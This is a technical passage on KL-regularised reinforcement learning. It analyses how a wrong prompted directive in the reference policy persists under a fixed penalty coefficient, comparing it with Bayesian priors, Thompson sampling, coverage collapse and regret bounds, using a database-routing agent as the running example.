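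After n legacy queries, the learner's average log-odds for the truth are −4.6 + 0.58n, which reaches zero, or even odds, after 7.9 queries. With queries to the new database, this takes 8.6. Individual runs vary a good deal. Four legacy failures in a row are enough to cross even odds, and the chance of that is 24%.

The anchored policy's log-odds at the optimum are −L + Δ/β, which is −4.6 + 2.5 at β = 0.2 and does not depend on n. In Korbak and colleagues' formula, the learner conditions on a single observation, that its action was optimal. Repeated queries improve the estimate of each route's reward, and therefore of that observation's likelihood, but the learner applies the likelihood only once.

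(Levine's framework has one optimality variable per step, so evidence does add up within a trajectory that pays a reward at every step. It does not add up across training episodes.)

Dividing Δ/β by the Bayesian learner's average gain per trial converts any β into an equivalent number of trials. The figures are derived for the database example.

| β | Evidence from the reward (nats) | Equivalent Bayesian trials | New route at the optimum |
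|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | about 2 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4–5 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 9 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 17–19 | 99.6% |
| 0.001 | 500 | 860–940 | over 99.9% |

At β = 0.2, the optimal policy resembles a Bayesian learner that stopped updating after its fourth or fifth query.

### A penalty that shrinks as data accumulate

A branch of statistics that updates beliefs with losses instead of likelihoods shows what β would have to do to imitate a Bayesian. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, consider an analyst who cannot write down a full probability model of the data but can say how badly each candidate answer fits each observation. The analyst picks the distribution ν over candidates that minimises

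(expected total loss over all n observations) + KL(ν‖prior).

The solution is the prior multiplied by exp(−total loss) and rescaled, which statisticians call a Gibbs posterior or generalised posterior. It is the ordinary Bayesian posterior if the loss is the negative log-likelihood. Bissiri and colleagues prove that the second term must be the KL divergence if updating on two observations in turn is to give the same answer as updating on both at once.

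The losses add up with each observation, while the KL term keeps a weight of one. Dividing everything by n gives

(average loss) + (1/n) · KL(ν‖prior).

This has the form of the penalised objective, with average loss in place of average reward and 1/n in place of β. To accumulate evidence as a Bayesian does, the anchored policy would therefore need a penalty coefficient that falls as 1/n. (This step is derived here, since Bissiri and colleagues do not discuss reinforcement learning.) If β is fixed, multiplying the penalised objective by n gives the total reward with a penalty of nβ. The weight of the directive then grows in proportion to the data, as if the engineer repeated the instruction after every query.

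For the database, suppose the agent tries both routes on every request and counts a failure as a loss of 1. The Gibbs formula requires a loss for every candidate after each observation, and a single query shows the result of only one route. The new route's loss is lower by 0.5 per request on average, so the evidence after n requests is 0.5n nats. It overcomes the directive's 4.6 nats after about nine requests, when 1/n has fallen to the break-even coefficient of 0.109.

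The scale of the loss still has to be chosen. Multiplying the loss by a weight w makes the learner respond w times as fast and changes the schedule to β = 1/(wn). In ordinary Bayesian inference the probability model fixes this scale, but a reward of 1 for a successful query doesn't determine how many nats the success should count for. Bissiri and colleagues list several ways of choosing w without recommending one. Their options include spreading the uncertainty over a range of weights, matching the posterior's intervals to conventional confidence intervals, and asking how many observations the prior should count for. *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (2017) sets the scale by matching the information in large samples, so that the result agrees with ordinary Bayes when the probability model is correct.

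Counting the prior in observations suits a written directive best, because an engineer can often judge how much experience should be enough to overrule it. If the directive should count for m observations, the schedule is

β = (m/n) · (Δ/L),

which reaches the break-even coefficient at n = m. With m = 50 in the database example, β is 5.4/n. The formula is a derivation, and it requires a value for Δ, which the engineer doesn't know before training. The smallest reward gap worth correcting is a reasonable substitute. Resetting the reference during training is another way to let evidence build up.

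Bissiri and colleagues also allow information that has no probability model, such as an expert's statement that a quantity is close to zero. The analyst writes a loss for the statement and adds it to the losses from the data. A directive could be added the same way, as a single loss of 4.6 nats, and the results of later queries would outweigh it.

### Beliefs about actions and beliefs about the world

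The Bayesian learner and the prompted reference both start at 99 to 1, but the learner's odds are about the success rates of two databases, while the reference's odds are about what a language model would do after reading an instruction. The model may choose the legacy route simply because the prompt tells it to. Levine makes a similar point about the action prior in his framework, which is the probability of taking an action before considering any reward, not the probability that the action is optimal.

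The two can behave the same way at the start. Thompson sampling, a common way for a Bayesian learner to act, picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. With 99% belief in the outdated success rates, a Thompson sampler queries the legacy database 99% of the time, as the prompted reference does. After ten failures in a row, it would hardly ever query that database, while the reference would not have changed.

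Levine also shows that we can move any non-uniform action prior into the reward, leaving a uniform prior. For the database example at β = 0.2, the prompted reference is equivalent to a uniform reference plus a penalty of βL = 0.92 on every query to the new database. This penalty turns the new database's advantage of 0.5 into a deficit of 0.42. Evidence about the databases can refute a belief that the legacy database succeeds 80% of the time, but it cannot refute the penalty, which is not a belief about the databases.

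Beliefs about the world also let an agent use evidence about one action to judge another. The Bayesian learner's hypotheses link the two success rates, so after four legacy failures it favours the new database without having queried it. In the formula for π*, each route's reward is evidence only about that route. An agent whose knowledge consists of action probabilities needs some experience of the new database before it can learn that it is good.

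### When a wrong prior washes out

The Bayesian learner's prior "washes out", meaning the data come to dominate it, because the evidence grows in proportion to n while the prior contributes a constant. Even extreme priors take surprisingly few trials to override. In the table, the number of trials is L divided by the average evidence per query, and the two routes give the ends of each range.

| Prior odds against the truth | L (nats) | Bayesian trials to reach even odds | Break-even β for the anchored policy |
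|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 2.2 | 4 | 0.228 |
| 99 to 1 | 4.6 | 8–9 | 0.109 |
| 999 to 1 | 6.9 | 12–13 | 0.072 |
| A million to 1 | 13.8 | 24–26 | 0.036 |
| A trillion to 1 | 27.6 | 47–52 | 0.018 |
| No probability on the truth | infinite | never | none |

*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual condition for a wrong prior to lose its influence as a "grain of truth". If the prior gives the true environment even a tiny probability, its influence fades over a long enough run.

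A Bayesian learner cannot recover from a prior that gives the true hypothesis zero probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and zero times any likelihood is zero. Cromwell's rule is the advice to avoid such priors for anything that is not logically impossible. The anchored policy has exactly the same weakness. If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, no finite reward can make the anchored policy choose it.

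A grain of truth is also not enough if the learner's hypotheses assign the wrong success rates. Suppose the Bayesian learner considers only two hypotheses about the legacy database, that it works normally and succeeds 80% of the time, or that it is practically shut down and succeeds 1% of the time. The real rate is still 30%. Each failure favours the shutdown hypothesis by 1.6 nats, but each success favours normal operation by 4.4 nats, because successes would be rare after a shutdown. With 30% successes, the average query adds 0.2 nats in favour of normal operation (a derivation). Unless its prior on normal operation is zero, the learner becomes increasingly certain that the database works 80% of the time.

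The likelihood is wrong here, because neither hypothesis allows for a database that has lost most of its records. Bissiri and colleagues show that under a wrong model the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution of the data. Statisticians usually credit this result to Robert Berk, and Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart later extended it. The divergence of the true 30% rate from the 80% hypothesis is 0.58 nats, and from the 1% hypothesis 0.78 nats. More data would therefore make the learner more confident in the 80% hypothesis, although they would correct a wrong prior if the likelihood were right.

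In reinforcement learning, the closest counterpart of a wrong likelihood is a faulty reward, such as a checker that counts an outdated record as a success. Although a wrong directive resembles a wrong prior, which should be the milder problem, it is as persistent as a wrong likelihood when β is fixed above break-even, because the agent could collect results forever without correcting it.

### Learners that choose their own data

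The Bayesian learner recovered quickly because both routes gave it evidence about whether the directive was right. It could follow the directive, stay on the legacy database, and learn from the failures there that the directive was wrong. Recovery takes much longer if the favoured action provides no such evidence.

In a modified example, the learner already knows that the legacy database succeeds 30% of the time and is uncertain only about the new one. It starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the new database succeeds 10% of the time rather than 80%, which is the true rate. A passive learner that reads a log of other people's queries to the new database gains an average of 1.36 nats of evidence per entry, so it needs three or four entries on average to overcome those odds.

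A Thompson sampler has no such log. It queries the new database only when it happens to draw the true hypothesis, which it does 1% of the time, so it waits 100 queries on average for its first useful result. A success multiplies the odds by eight and raises its belief in the truth to 7.5%, after which the next useful query takes about 13 more attempts. A second success raises the belief to 39%, and a third takes it past even odds. The whole process takes about 116 queries even if all three attempts succeed. A learner that always takes the action with the highest expected reward never recovers at all, because it expects the new database to succeed 10.7% of the time and therefore never tries it. (These figures are derivations.)

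In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) measure this problem for two actions and two candidate models. They use regret, the expected reward a learner loses by not always taking the best action. If the prior gives the true model a probability of p, the regret over T rounds is at most of order √(T/p), provided no single result can change the learner's beliefs too much. They also construct a case in which a Thompson sampler's regret is of that order. One action succeeds half the time under both models. The other succeeds slightly more than half the time under the true model and slightly less under the false one. The learner favours the false model, so it mostly takes the first action, whose results cannot correct that belief.

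A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Let δ be the difference between the two actions' success rates. The learner tries the disputed action in a fraction p of the rounds, and each try yields evidence of order δ². It therefore needs about 1/(pδ²) rounds to correct its belief and loses δ in nearly all of them, for a total loss of about 1/(pδ). This loss cannot exceed δT, the loss from being wrong in all T rounds. The loss is largest when these two amounts are equal, which happens at δ = 1/√(pT) and gives a loss of √(T/p).

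The Thompson sampler is much more sensitive to a low p than a passive learner is. Lowering p from 1% to 0.01% doubles the log-odds to overcome, and so doubles the number of observations the passive learner needs, but it multiplies the Thompson sampler's worst-case regret by ten. Liu and Li also find that when the prior favours the truth, the regret is of order √((1 − p)T). Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, the two formulas give a regret of 10 when the prior puts 99% on the truth and 1,000 when it puts 1% on the truth.

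Bad luck at the start does limited damage to the learner's belief in the truth. Liu and Li prove that the reciprocal of this belief has a constant expected value, so a belief of 1% has at most a one in ten chance of dropping to 0.1% before it recovers. The learner recovers slowly because it explores too little, and Liu and Li suggest that Thompson sampling may explore too little in general.

Simchowitz and colleagues examine priors that are only slightly wrong, over short tasks where there is no time for them to wash out. They compare a Thompson sampler that has the correct prior with one that has a misspecified prior. The difference in their total expected reward is at most

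2H² · TV · B,

where H is the number of steps in the task and B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions. TV is the total variation distance between the two priors, meaning the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event.

Suppose an agent handles many short tasks of ten queries, each with its own legacy and new database. The records have moved in 3% of the tasks, but the agent's prior probability of a move is 1%. The total variation distance is 0.02 and B is 0.5, so the agent loses at most 2 × 100 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2 successful queries per task because of its wrong prior, out of the 5 that a learner could lose by always choosing wrongly. For a prior that is 99% wrong about a single task, the bound is useless because it allows 99 lost successes in ten queries, and Liu and Li's result is the relevant one.

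The bound contains H² because the learner's actions determine what data it sees. At each step, the two learners' posteriors differ by at most 2 · TV on average, so the chance that they pick different actions is also at most 2 · TV. If the learners were passive, seeing the same data whatever they chose, the loss would be at most 2 · TV · B per step and 2H · TV · B overall, or 0.2 successes in the example (derived from the proof by Simchowitz and colleagues). When learners choose their own data, one different action changes the results, beliefs and actions that follow. It can therefore lose up to H · B, which adds the second factor of H. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the bound cannot be improved in general, except for its constant, by constructing a case with far more actions than steps.

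Their remedy is to estimate the prior from earlier tasks. In simulations with six actions and ten steps per task, learners that estimated the prior this way soon outperformed a Thompson sampler with a fixed, misspecified prior. Likewise, a directive's author could check how often similar instructions have gone out of date.

### Whether to call the reference a prior

The main argument for calling the reference policy a prior is that a single update has the same mathematics as Bayes' rule. Log-odds from the reference and from the reward add up, and a reference that excludes an action works like a prior that excludes a hypothesis. The Bayesian reading also explains the KL term, which can otherwise look like an arbitrary safeguard. Korbak and colleagues observe that maximising reward without the term makes a language model collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs, whereas methods that minimise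 a divergence from a target distribution work well even when they are not equivalent to reinforcement learning.

The equivalence with Bayesian inference also makes the tools of Bayesian computation available. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses them to improve agents whose weights cannot be changed. The method takes a fixed language-model agent as the prior and runs several copies of it in parallel on the same task. A small trained model predicts how much reward each copy will receive, and at intervals the method drops the weaker copies and duplicates the stronger ones. As the number of copies grows, the surviving trajectories approach a sample from π*. In three test environments (online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game), the method beat prompting. With enough computation, it also beat GRPO, which updates the model's weights.

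Hwang and colleagues' method depends on the fixed agent being a reasonably good prior. If the agent's prompt contains a wrong directive, extra copies estimate π* more accurately but don't change it, so at β = 0.2 the share of trajectories that use the new database would settle at 11%. They also suggest keeping only the trajectory with the highest reward. This departs from π* and can exceed that limit as long as at least one copy tries the new database.

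In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) distinguish belief posteriors, which describe what a learner should believe after seeing data, from decision posteriors, which are randomised rules for choosing an action. They prove that a loss-based update is a belief posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Otherwise, the baseline distribution is a default rule that "need not be a prior belief about outcomes". They also derive the KL penalty without appealing to belief, by showing that it is the only one in a broad family of penalties that lets a decision-maker treat two unrelated problems separately.

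For the database agent that tries both routes on every request, the Gibbs posterior with a loss of 1 per failure passes their test. It equals the posterior of a Bayesian who assumes that the better route succeeds 73% of the time and the other 50%. Those rates are wrong, but they lead to the right choice. To reproduce a fixed β of 0.2, the Bayesian would have to change the assumed success rate of the better route as data accumulate, from 62% after 10 requests to 50.1% after 1,000. (These figures are derived.) A consistent Bayesian would not conclude from every new result that all the results so far were less informative than it had thought.

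Another objection is that the anchored policy's randomness does not reflect uncertainty. At β = 0.1, the optimal agent sends 60% of its queries to the new database and 40% to the legacy one, even if it knows both success rates exactly. A Thompson sampler's choices also vary, but the variation disappears as it learns. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) attributes the standard framework's poor performance on simple tasks to its failure to account for what the learner doesn't know. It proposes K-learning, a variant that uses estimates of uncertainty to direct exploration. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) argues that treating exponentiated rewards as probabilities can produce arbitrarily poor posteriors, with the worst results in tasks that require long exploration. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*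 describes the inference in control as inference as "computation, not statistical inference".

These objections do not affect the formula for π*, and calling the reference a prior does no harm in finding the optimum for a given β. But readers who know Bayesian statistics will expect enough data to override a wrong prior, so the word misleads them about how the policy will respond to more data. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account is preliminary and gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

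## Estimating how much experience recovery takes

A β below break-even guarantees only that the optimal policy favours the right behaviour. To reach that policy, the agent must try the right behaviour, collect enough results to tell that it earns more reward, and shift its probabilities towards it. The experience each step requires depends on different quantities. In the database example, about three queries to the new database can show that it is better, but a plain policy-gradient algorithm can need thousands before its policy favours the new database.

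Unless a source is named, the figures are derivations for an agent that starts as a copy of the prompted reference.

### Trying the right behaviour

At a probability of 1%, the agent needs 100 attempts on average to query the new database once. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines response coverage as the expected number of samples needed to see one optimal response, averaged over prompts. A lower figure is better, and the database agent starts at 100.

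The worst prompts dominate the average. If the agent chose the new database 50% of the time on half its prompts and 1% of the time on the rest, it would use the new database for about a quarter of all prompts, but its coverage figure would be 51.

When GRPO compares the responses in a group, many groups contain no query to the new database at all:

| Group size | Chance of at least one new-database query |
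|---|---|
| 8 | 8% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 300 | 95% |

Larger groups are more likely to contain both routes, but each trial still takes 100 samples on average.

The agent learns nothing about the choice from a group without that contrast. GRPO scores each response by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. If all the rewards are equal, these differences are zero and the reward contributes no gradient. On a mathematics problem that the agent solves 1% of the time, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm on which GRPO builds, has a similar problem. Huang and colleagues note that when rewards are 0 or 1, its estimated gradient is zero unless the batch contains a correct response.

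The database example is less obvious because legacy queries succeed 30% of the time, so 94% of all-legacy groups of eight contain both successes and failures. The rewards in these groups vary, so the gradient is not zero, but it still can't change which route the policy chooses. All eight responses chose the same route, so each contributes the same gradient for that choice, multiplied by its own score. The scores sum to zero, so these contributions cancel. The remaining gradient reinforces the wording of the queries that happened to succeed.

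The KL penalty still applies in groups with no useful reward signal, so once the agent has moved away from the reference, the penalty pushes it back.

Informative queries are even scarcer if the directive is wrong only in some situations. If the records have moved for 5% of requests, only one query in 2,000 is informative. For the twenty-step procedure described earlier, one success takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ attempts, so the other two factors hardly matter.

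### Telling that it pays more

Suppose the agent already knows how often the legacy database succeeds, which is realistic because it uses it constantly. After n queries to the new database, the standard error of the estimated success rate is σ/√n, where σ² is the variance of a single result. For the gap Δ to be twice the standard error, n must be 4σ²/Δ². If the agent tries the new database with probability p, the total number of samples is

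N ≈ 4σ² / (p · Δ²).

| Success rate of the new database | Reward gap (Δ) | Queries to the new database | Total samples at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5 | 3 | 300 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 40% | 0.1 | 96 | 9,600 |
| 35% | 0.05 | 364 | 36,400 |

The top row is only a rough guide, because the formula uses an approximation that is poor for so few trials. Making the gap ten times smaller increases the number of samples needed more than a hundredfold. It also reduces the break-even coefficient tenfold, from 0.109 to 0.011, so a small improvement is harder to detect and easier for the penalty to suppress.

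The formula assumes that p stays fixed while the agent collects evidence. An agent that acts on its early results can change p, and an unlucky failure can make it much less likely to try the new route again. Suppose the agent estimates each route's success rate from its own results and uses those estimates as the rewards in the formula for π*. Its first query to the new database has a 20% chance of failing. If it fails, the estimate for that database is 0, compared with 0.3 for the legacy one, and the log-odds of trying it again are −4.6 − 0.3/β. At β = 0.2 this means one further try in about 440 queries, and at β = 0.05 one in about 40,000. A weaker penalty gives a better optimum here, but it also makes the agent respond more strongly to a misleading first result.

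### Shifting the policy

Even an agent with exact values for both success rates takes time to change its behaviour, because each training step moves the policy only a little. How long it takes depends on the algorithm.

Let p be the probability of the right behaviour and z = ln[p/(1 − p)] its log-odds. The agent starts at z = −L and reaches even odds at z = 0. Differentiating the penalised objective with respect to p gives

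Δ − β(z + L).

The first term is the reward for shifting probability to the right behaviour. The second is the additional penalty, which grows from zero until it balances the first at the optimum given earlier, z = −L + Δ/β.

**Mirror descent.** At each step, this method multiplies the probability of every action by an exponential factor that depends on its reward minus the current penalty, then rescales. For two actions and small steps, the log-odds change at the rate

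dz/dt = Δ − β(z + L).

Time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so at a learning rate of 0.1 one unit is ten steps. The solution is

z(t) = −L + (Δ/β) · (1 − e^(−βt)),

and setting z to zero gives the time to even odds,

t = −(1/β) · ln(1 − βL/Δ).

As β approaches zero, the recovery time approaches L/Δ, which is 9.2 units in the database example. At the break-even coefficient, the logarithm's argument reaches zero, so the recovery time becomes infinite.

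**Softmax policy gradient.** Language models produce probabilities by applying the softmax function to scores called logits. In the simplest case, each action has its own logit and the algorithm follows the exact gradient of the objective. Changing a logit changes p at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). Since the two logits move in opposite directions, the log-odds change at the rate

dz/dt = 2p(1 − p) · [Δ − β(z + L)].

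This is the mirror-descent speed multiplied by 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at even odds but only 0.02 when p is 1%. With no penalty, integrating from −L to 0 gives

t = (2L + e^L − e^(−L)) / (2Δ).

The e^L term is the initial odds against the right behaviour. These odds are 99 in the database example, so the time to even odds is about 108 units. With mirror descent, the time depends on the logarithm of those odds.

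| β | Mirror descent from 1% | Policy gradient from 1% | Mirror descent from 0.1% | Policy gradient from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 9.2 | 108 | 13.8 | 1,013 |
| 0.05 | 12.3 | 123 | 23.5 | about 1,150 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 164 | never | never |
| 0.11 | never | never | never | never |

Without a KL penalty, making the right route ten times rarer increases recovery time by about half under mirror descent, but makes it more than nine times longer under policy gradient. When the right route's starting probability is 0.1%, the break-even value of β is 0.072, so neither algorithm recovers at β = 0.1.

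The two algorithms are slow at different stages. With policy gradient and no penalty, the first doubling of the probability, from 1% to 2%, takes 51 of the 108 units, and the success rate rises only from 30.5% to 31% in that time. Mirror descent makes the same change in 1.4 units, but slows down near the end if β is close to break-even. At β = 0.1, moving from 20% to 50% takes 15 of its 25 units.

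An agent whose own prompt omits the directive may avoid most of this delay, since its starting probability can be higher than the reference's. Policy gradient without a penalty takes 6.5 units to go from 20% to 50%.

The policy-gradient time already accounts for how rarely the agent samples the new route, because this contributes one factor of p to the gradient. Adding a separate waiting time for each trial would count the same delay twice. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch of 64 samples per step, 108 units come to about 1,080 steps and 69,000 samples. On average, these include about 3,600 queries to the new database, over a thousand times as many as the agent would need to tell that this database is better. The exact-gradient mirror-descent figures leave out sampling because that calculation treats each route's reward as known from the start.

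These times agree with a 2020 result by Jincheng Mei and colleagues. As Huang and colleagues summarise it, softmax policy gradient can stay near a suboptimal policy for a number of steps inversely proportional to both the initial probability of the best action and the reward gap. The formula above has the same form when the initial probability p₀ is small, since it is then approximately 1/(2Δp₀).

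Convergence proofs for these methods often use an inequality of the form

shortfall in reward ≤ c · (1/p) · size of the gradient,

where 1/p is a simplified version, for a single best action, of the coverage term that Huang and colleagues give. The two-action example satisfies it exactly, with c = 1/√2. At p = 1%, the agent falls short of the best success rate by 0.495 while its gradient has a size of only 0.007. A tiny gradient can therefore mean that the agent is far from the optimum and rarely samples the behaviour that would improve it.

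For mirror descent without a fixed anchor, Huang and colleagues show that the shortfall after time t is at most ln(C)/t, where C is the initial coverage. With C = 100, this bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.25, or even odds in the example, by t = 18.4. The exact solution reaches that level at t = 9.2.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also affects the speed. When only correct responses earn a reward of 1 and correct responses are rare, the standard deviation is small, so the division enlarges the update. With very large groups and no penalty, an agent that starts at 1% correct reaches even odds in 9.9 units, compared with 54 for plain policy gradient. From 0.1%, it takes 32 units instead of 506. The time now grows with the square root of the initial odds. The database agent gains much less, because the legacy route's mixed results keep the standard deviation near 0.5 throughout.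 Its time falls from 108 units to about 50. (Small groups lose much of this benefit because most of them contain no correct response.)

### Losing good coverage during training

Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can be extremely slow, because the right behaviour may become rarer during training even while the average reward rises. They call this coverage collapse. An agent with a reasonable starting probability may therefore not recover as quickly as the figures so far suggest.

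Their theorem covers tasks with one prompt, rewards between 0 and 1, and an initial coverage figure of at most 6, so the initial model gives an optimal response at least one time in six. For any target ε up to 1/64, they construct a task on which REINFORCE can come within ε of the best possible reward and stay there only after its coverage figure has risen to the order of exp(c/√ε), where c is a positive constant. The number of steps needed is at least proportional to exp(c/√ε)/(α√ε), where α is the learning rate. The result holds for learning rates up to 1/5, with or without a KL penalty towards the initial model.

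Quartering ε doubles the exponent, so if c were 1, the coverage figure would be about 3,000 for ε = 1/64 and about 9 million for ε = 1/256. By contrast, a sample of 26 responses from the initial model would include an optimal one 99% of the time.

Collapse cannot happen with two behaviours and β below break-even, because any probability that the wrong behaviour loses goes to the right one. With three behaviours, that probability can go to a mediocre one instead. Softmax policy gradient changes each behaviour's logit at a rate equal to the behaviour's probability times the difference between its reward and the agent's average reward. A common behaviour that is slightly better than average can therefore gain faster than a rare, excellent one.

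Adding a third route to the database example shows this effect. Suppose a partial copy of the new database succeeds 70% of the time, and the agent currently chooses the legacy database 20% of the time, the copy 75% and the new database 5%. The agent's average success rate is 62.5%. With no penalty, the copy's logit rises at a rate of 0.75 × 0.075 = 0.056, and the new database's at 0.05 × 0.175 = 0.009.

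Under these equations, the new database's share falls from 5% to about 2.7% over the first 100 units of time, while the average success rate climbs to nearly 70%. By then the agent has mostly abandoned the legacy database, and the gap between the two remaining options, the copy and the new database, is only 0.1. The new database takes at least another 200 units to overtake the copy. An engineer who stopped at this plateau would see a large improvement over the directive and might not suspect that a better route existed.

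(This example is a derivation and much milder than the theorem's worst case. It has only one mediocre alternative, and the fall in coverage stays moderate.)

A KL penalty towards the initial model, which has good coverage, does little to prevent the collapse if it is weak enough to allow the final improvement. Huang and colleagues explain that β must be at most proportional to ε for the agent to come within ε of the best reward, and that such a weak penalty exerts no significant restoring force until coverage has become exponentially bad. In the three-route example, the fall from 5% to 2.7% changes the log-probability by 0.6 nats. At β = 0.001, this is equivalent to 0.0006 of reward, far too little to counteract the advantage of moving from the legacy database to the copy.

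The theorem shows that such tasks exist but doesn't show that they are common. It uses a separate parameter for each response and exact gradients. This rules out noise and interference between parameters as causes of the collapse, but it omits much of what happens in a real language model. Huang and colleagues expect the collapse to persist in more complex training but don't prove it. Their initial model is also a good starting point rather than one misled by a directive. For a misleading directive, the theorem suggests that even a measured 15% or 20% chance of the right behaviour does not ensure a quick recovery if a mediocre alternative is more common. Huang and colleagues propose resetting the reference during training as a remedy.

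### What regret and sample-complexity bounds cover

Recent theory gives more general estimates of the experience needed under a KL penalty. Most of it concerns bandits, problems where the agent makes one choice and immediately sees its reward. The usual measure is regularised regret, the accumulated shortfall on the penalised objective.

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* analyses an algorithm called KL-UCB. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each action, larger for actions with fewer trials, and limits the result to a maximum of 1. The policy is then π_ref multiplied by the exponential of this optimistic estimate divided by β. For K actions and T rounds, the regularised regret is at most of order

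(K/β) · (log T)² under strong regularisation, and √(K · T · log T) under weak regularisation,

apart from some other logarithmic factors. The paper also proves lower bounds that nearly match. The boundary lies around T = K/β². For two databases, strong regularisation therefore applies after about 50 queries at β = 0.2, 800 at β = 0.05 and 2 million at β = 0.001. A small penalty of the size now common in reasoning-model training may leave the learner in the weak regime for a long time.

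The bonus addresses the scarcity of trials. Suppose β = 0.2 and the agent has learned that the legacy database succeeds 30% of the time, but has hardly tried the new one. KL-UCB treats the new database's reward as 1, so its log-odds are −4.6 + 0.7/0.2 = −1.1 and the agent tries it 25% of the time instead of 1%. As results come in, the bonus shrinks and the agent's use of the new database falls to the optimal 11%.

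Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, study an algorithm without a bonus, which fits a reward model to its past results and samples from the corresponding π*. The algorithm keeps exploring to some extent because its policy is random and the reference gives every action some probability. Their regret bound grows only slowly with T, but it contains the factor e^(2/β), which is about 7.4 at β = 1, 22,000 at β = 0.2 and 5 × 10⁸ at β = 0.1.

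The factor arises because the algorithm learns from data generated by one policy but must predict well for another. With rewards between 0 and 1, the probabilities that two policies of this form assign to the same action can differ by a factor of up to e^(2/β). At any β low enough for the database agent to recover, the guarantee is too loose to be useful. The algorithm may perform better than this upper bound, but the earlier example of a failed first query shows how a weak penalty can delay the algorithm. Wang and colleagues likewise find that greedy sampling has a better guarantee than explicit exploration under strong regularisation, and that this reverses as the penalty weakens.

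Learning from stored data raises the cost of scarcity in a different way, because the agent cannot decide to gather more. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, consider n records collected by the reference policy itself. For S situations and A actions, they bound the shortfall on the penalised objective by order

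S · A · C / (β · n) under strong regularisation, and √(S · A · C / n) under weak regularisation,

again apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove matching lower bounds. C is the largest ratio of an action's probability under π* to its probability under the reference.

In the database example, C is 11 at β = 0.2, 60 at β = 0.1 and nearly 100 at β = 0.05. The ratio C/β is therefore about 36 times as large at β = 0.05 as at β = 0.2, and the bound requires about 36 times as many records for the same error, provided both are in the strong regime. The extra records are needed because the policy to be learned at β = 0.05 departs further from the directive.

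The pessimistic algorithm in Ji and colleagues' paper subtracts a margin from each estimated reward to avoid relying on lucky results. The margin is larger for actions with fewer records. A misleading reference produces few records of the right behaviour, so the subtraction favours the directive. Suppose the log contains 10,000 queries, about 100 of them to the new database, and the observed success rates are exactly 80% for the new database and 30% for the legacy one. With the paper's margin at 95% confidence, the estimates fall to 0.38 and 0.26. At β = 0.05, the learned policy then uses the new database only 11% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the optimal policy. The log would need about 19,000 records for the learned policy to use both databases equally often. An engineer could reduce this number by logging some deliberate queries to the new database, though the paper's guarantee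 assumes that the reference generated the data.

(In this literature, "misspecification" can mean something other than a wrong reference. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, use it for a reward model too simple to represent the true rewards.)

An agent can have low regularised regret without having overcome the guidance. At β = 0.2, an agent that ignored all its results and followed the outdated directive for 10,000 queries would accumulate regularised regret of only about 160. Its ordinary regret, compared with always using the new database, would be 4,950 failed queries.

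The faster rates don't apply when performance is measured by unpenalised reward. According to *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best policy can grow as 1/ε for the penalised objective, but the lower bound for unpenalised reward remains of order 1/ε². Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many samples for the penalised objective and four times as many for unpenalised reward. For recovery from misleading guidance, a bound on regularised regret is useful only after the engineer has checked that β is below break-even.

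### Paying for a poor prior with samples

In *How Can LLM Guide RL?*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) make a more optimistic claim about wrong guidance. Their algorithm, LINVIT, uses a language model's action probabilities as the reference in tasks with several steps. They argue that a good prior reduces the number of samples needed, and that with a poor one the agent can still find a nearly optimal policy for the original task if it collects enough data.

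LINVIT can promise this because its penalty coefficient depends on how wrong the prior is. If the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the language model's policy is at most D, and the acceptable loss of reward is ε, the theorem sets

β = ε / (2D).

Following the optimal policy then incurs a penalty of at most ε/2. The policy that maximises the penalised objective scores at least as high on that objective as the optimal policy does, so its reward before the penalty is at most ε/2 below the best possible. The other half of ε allows for errors in learning.

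In the database example, a policy that always uses the new database diverges from the reference by ln 100, or 4.6 nats. With ε = 0.05, the rule gives β = 0.0054, about a twentieth of the break-even coefficient. For the twenty-step procedure, the divergence is 42.6 nats and the rule gives β = 0.0006. LINVIT therefore avoids a fixed penalty that reward cannot overcome, but the engineer needs an upper bound on D, which requires some idea of how far the guidance is from an optimal policy that nobody has found yet.

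The algorithm also explores deliberately, using an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each action's value. At each step of an H-step task, with probability 1/H, it takes the action whose two estimates differ most. Otherwise, it follows the best policy under the optimistic estimates. In a ten-step task, it can therefore try an untested action about 10% of the time, even if the language model almost never suggests that action.

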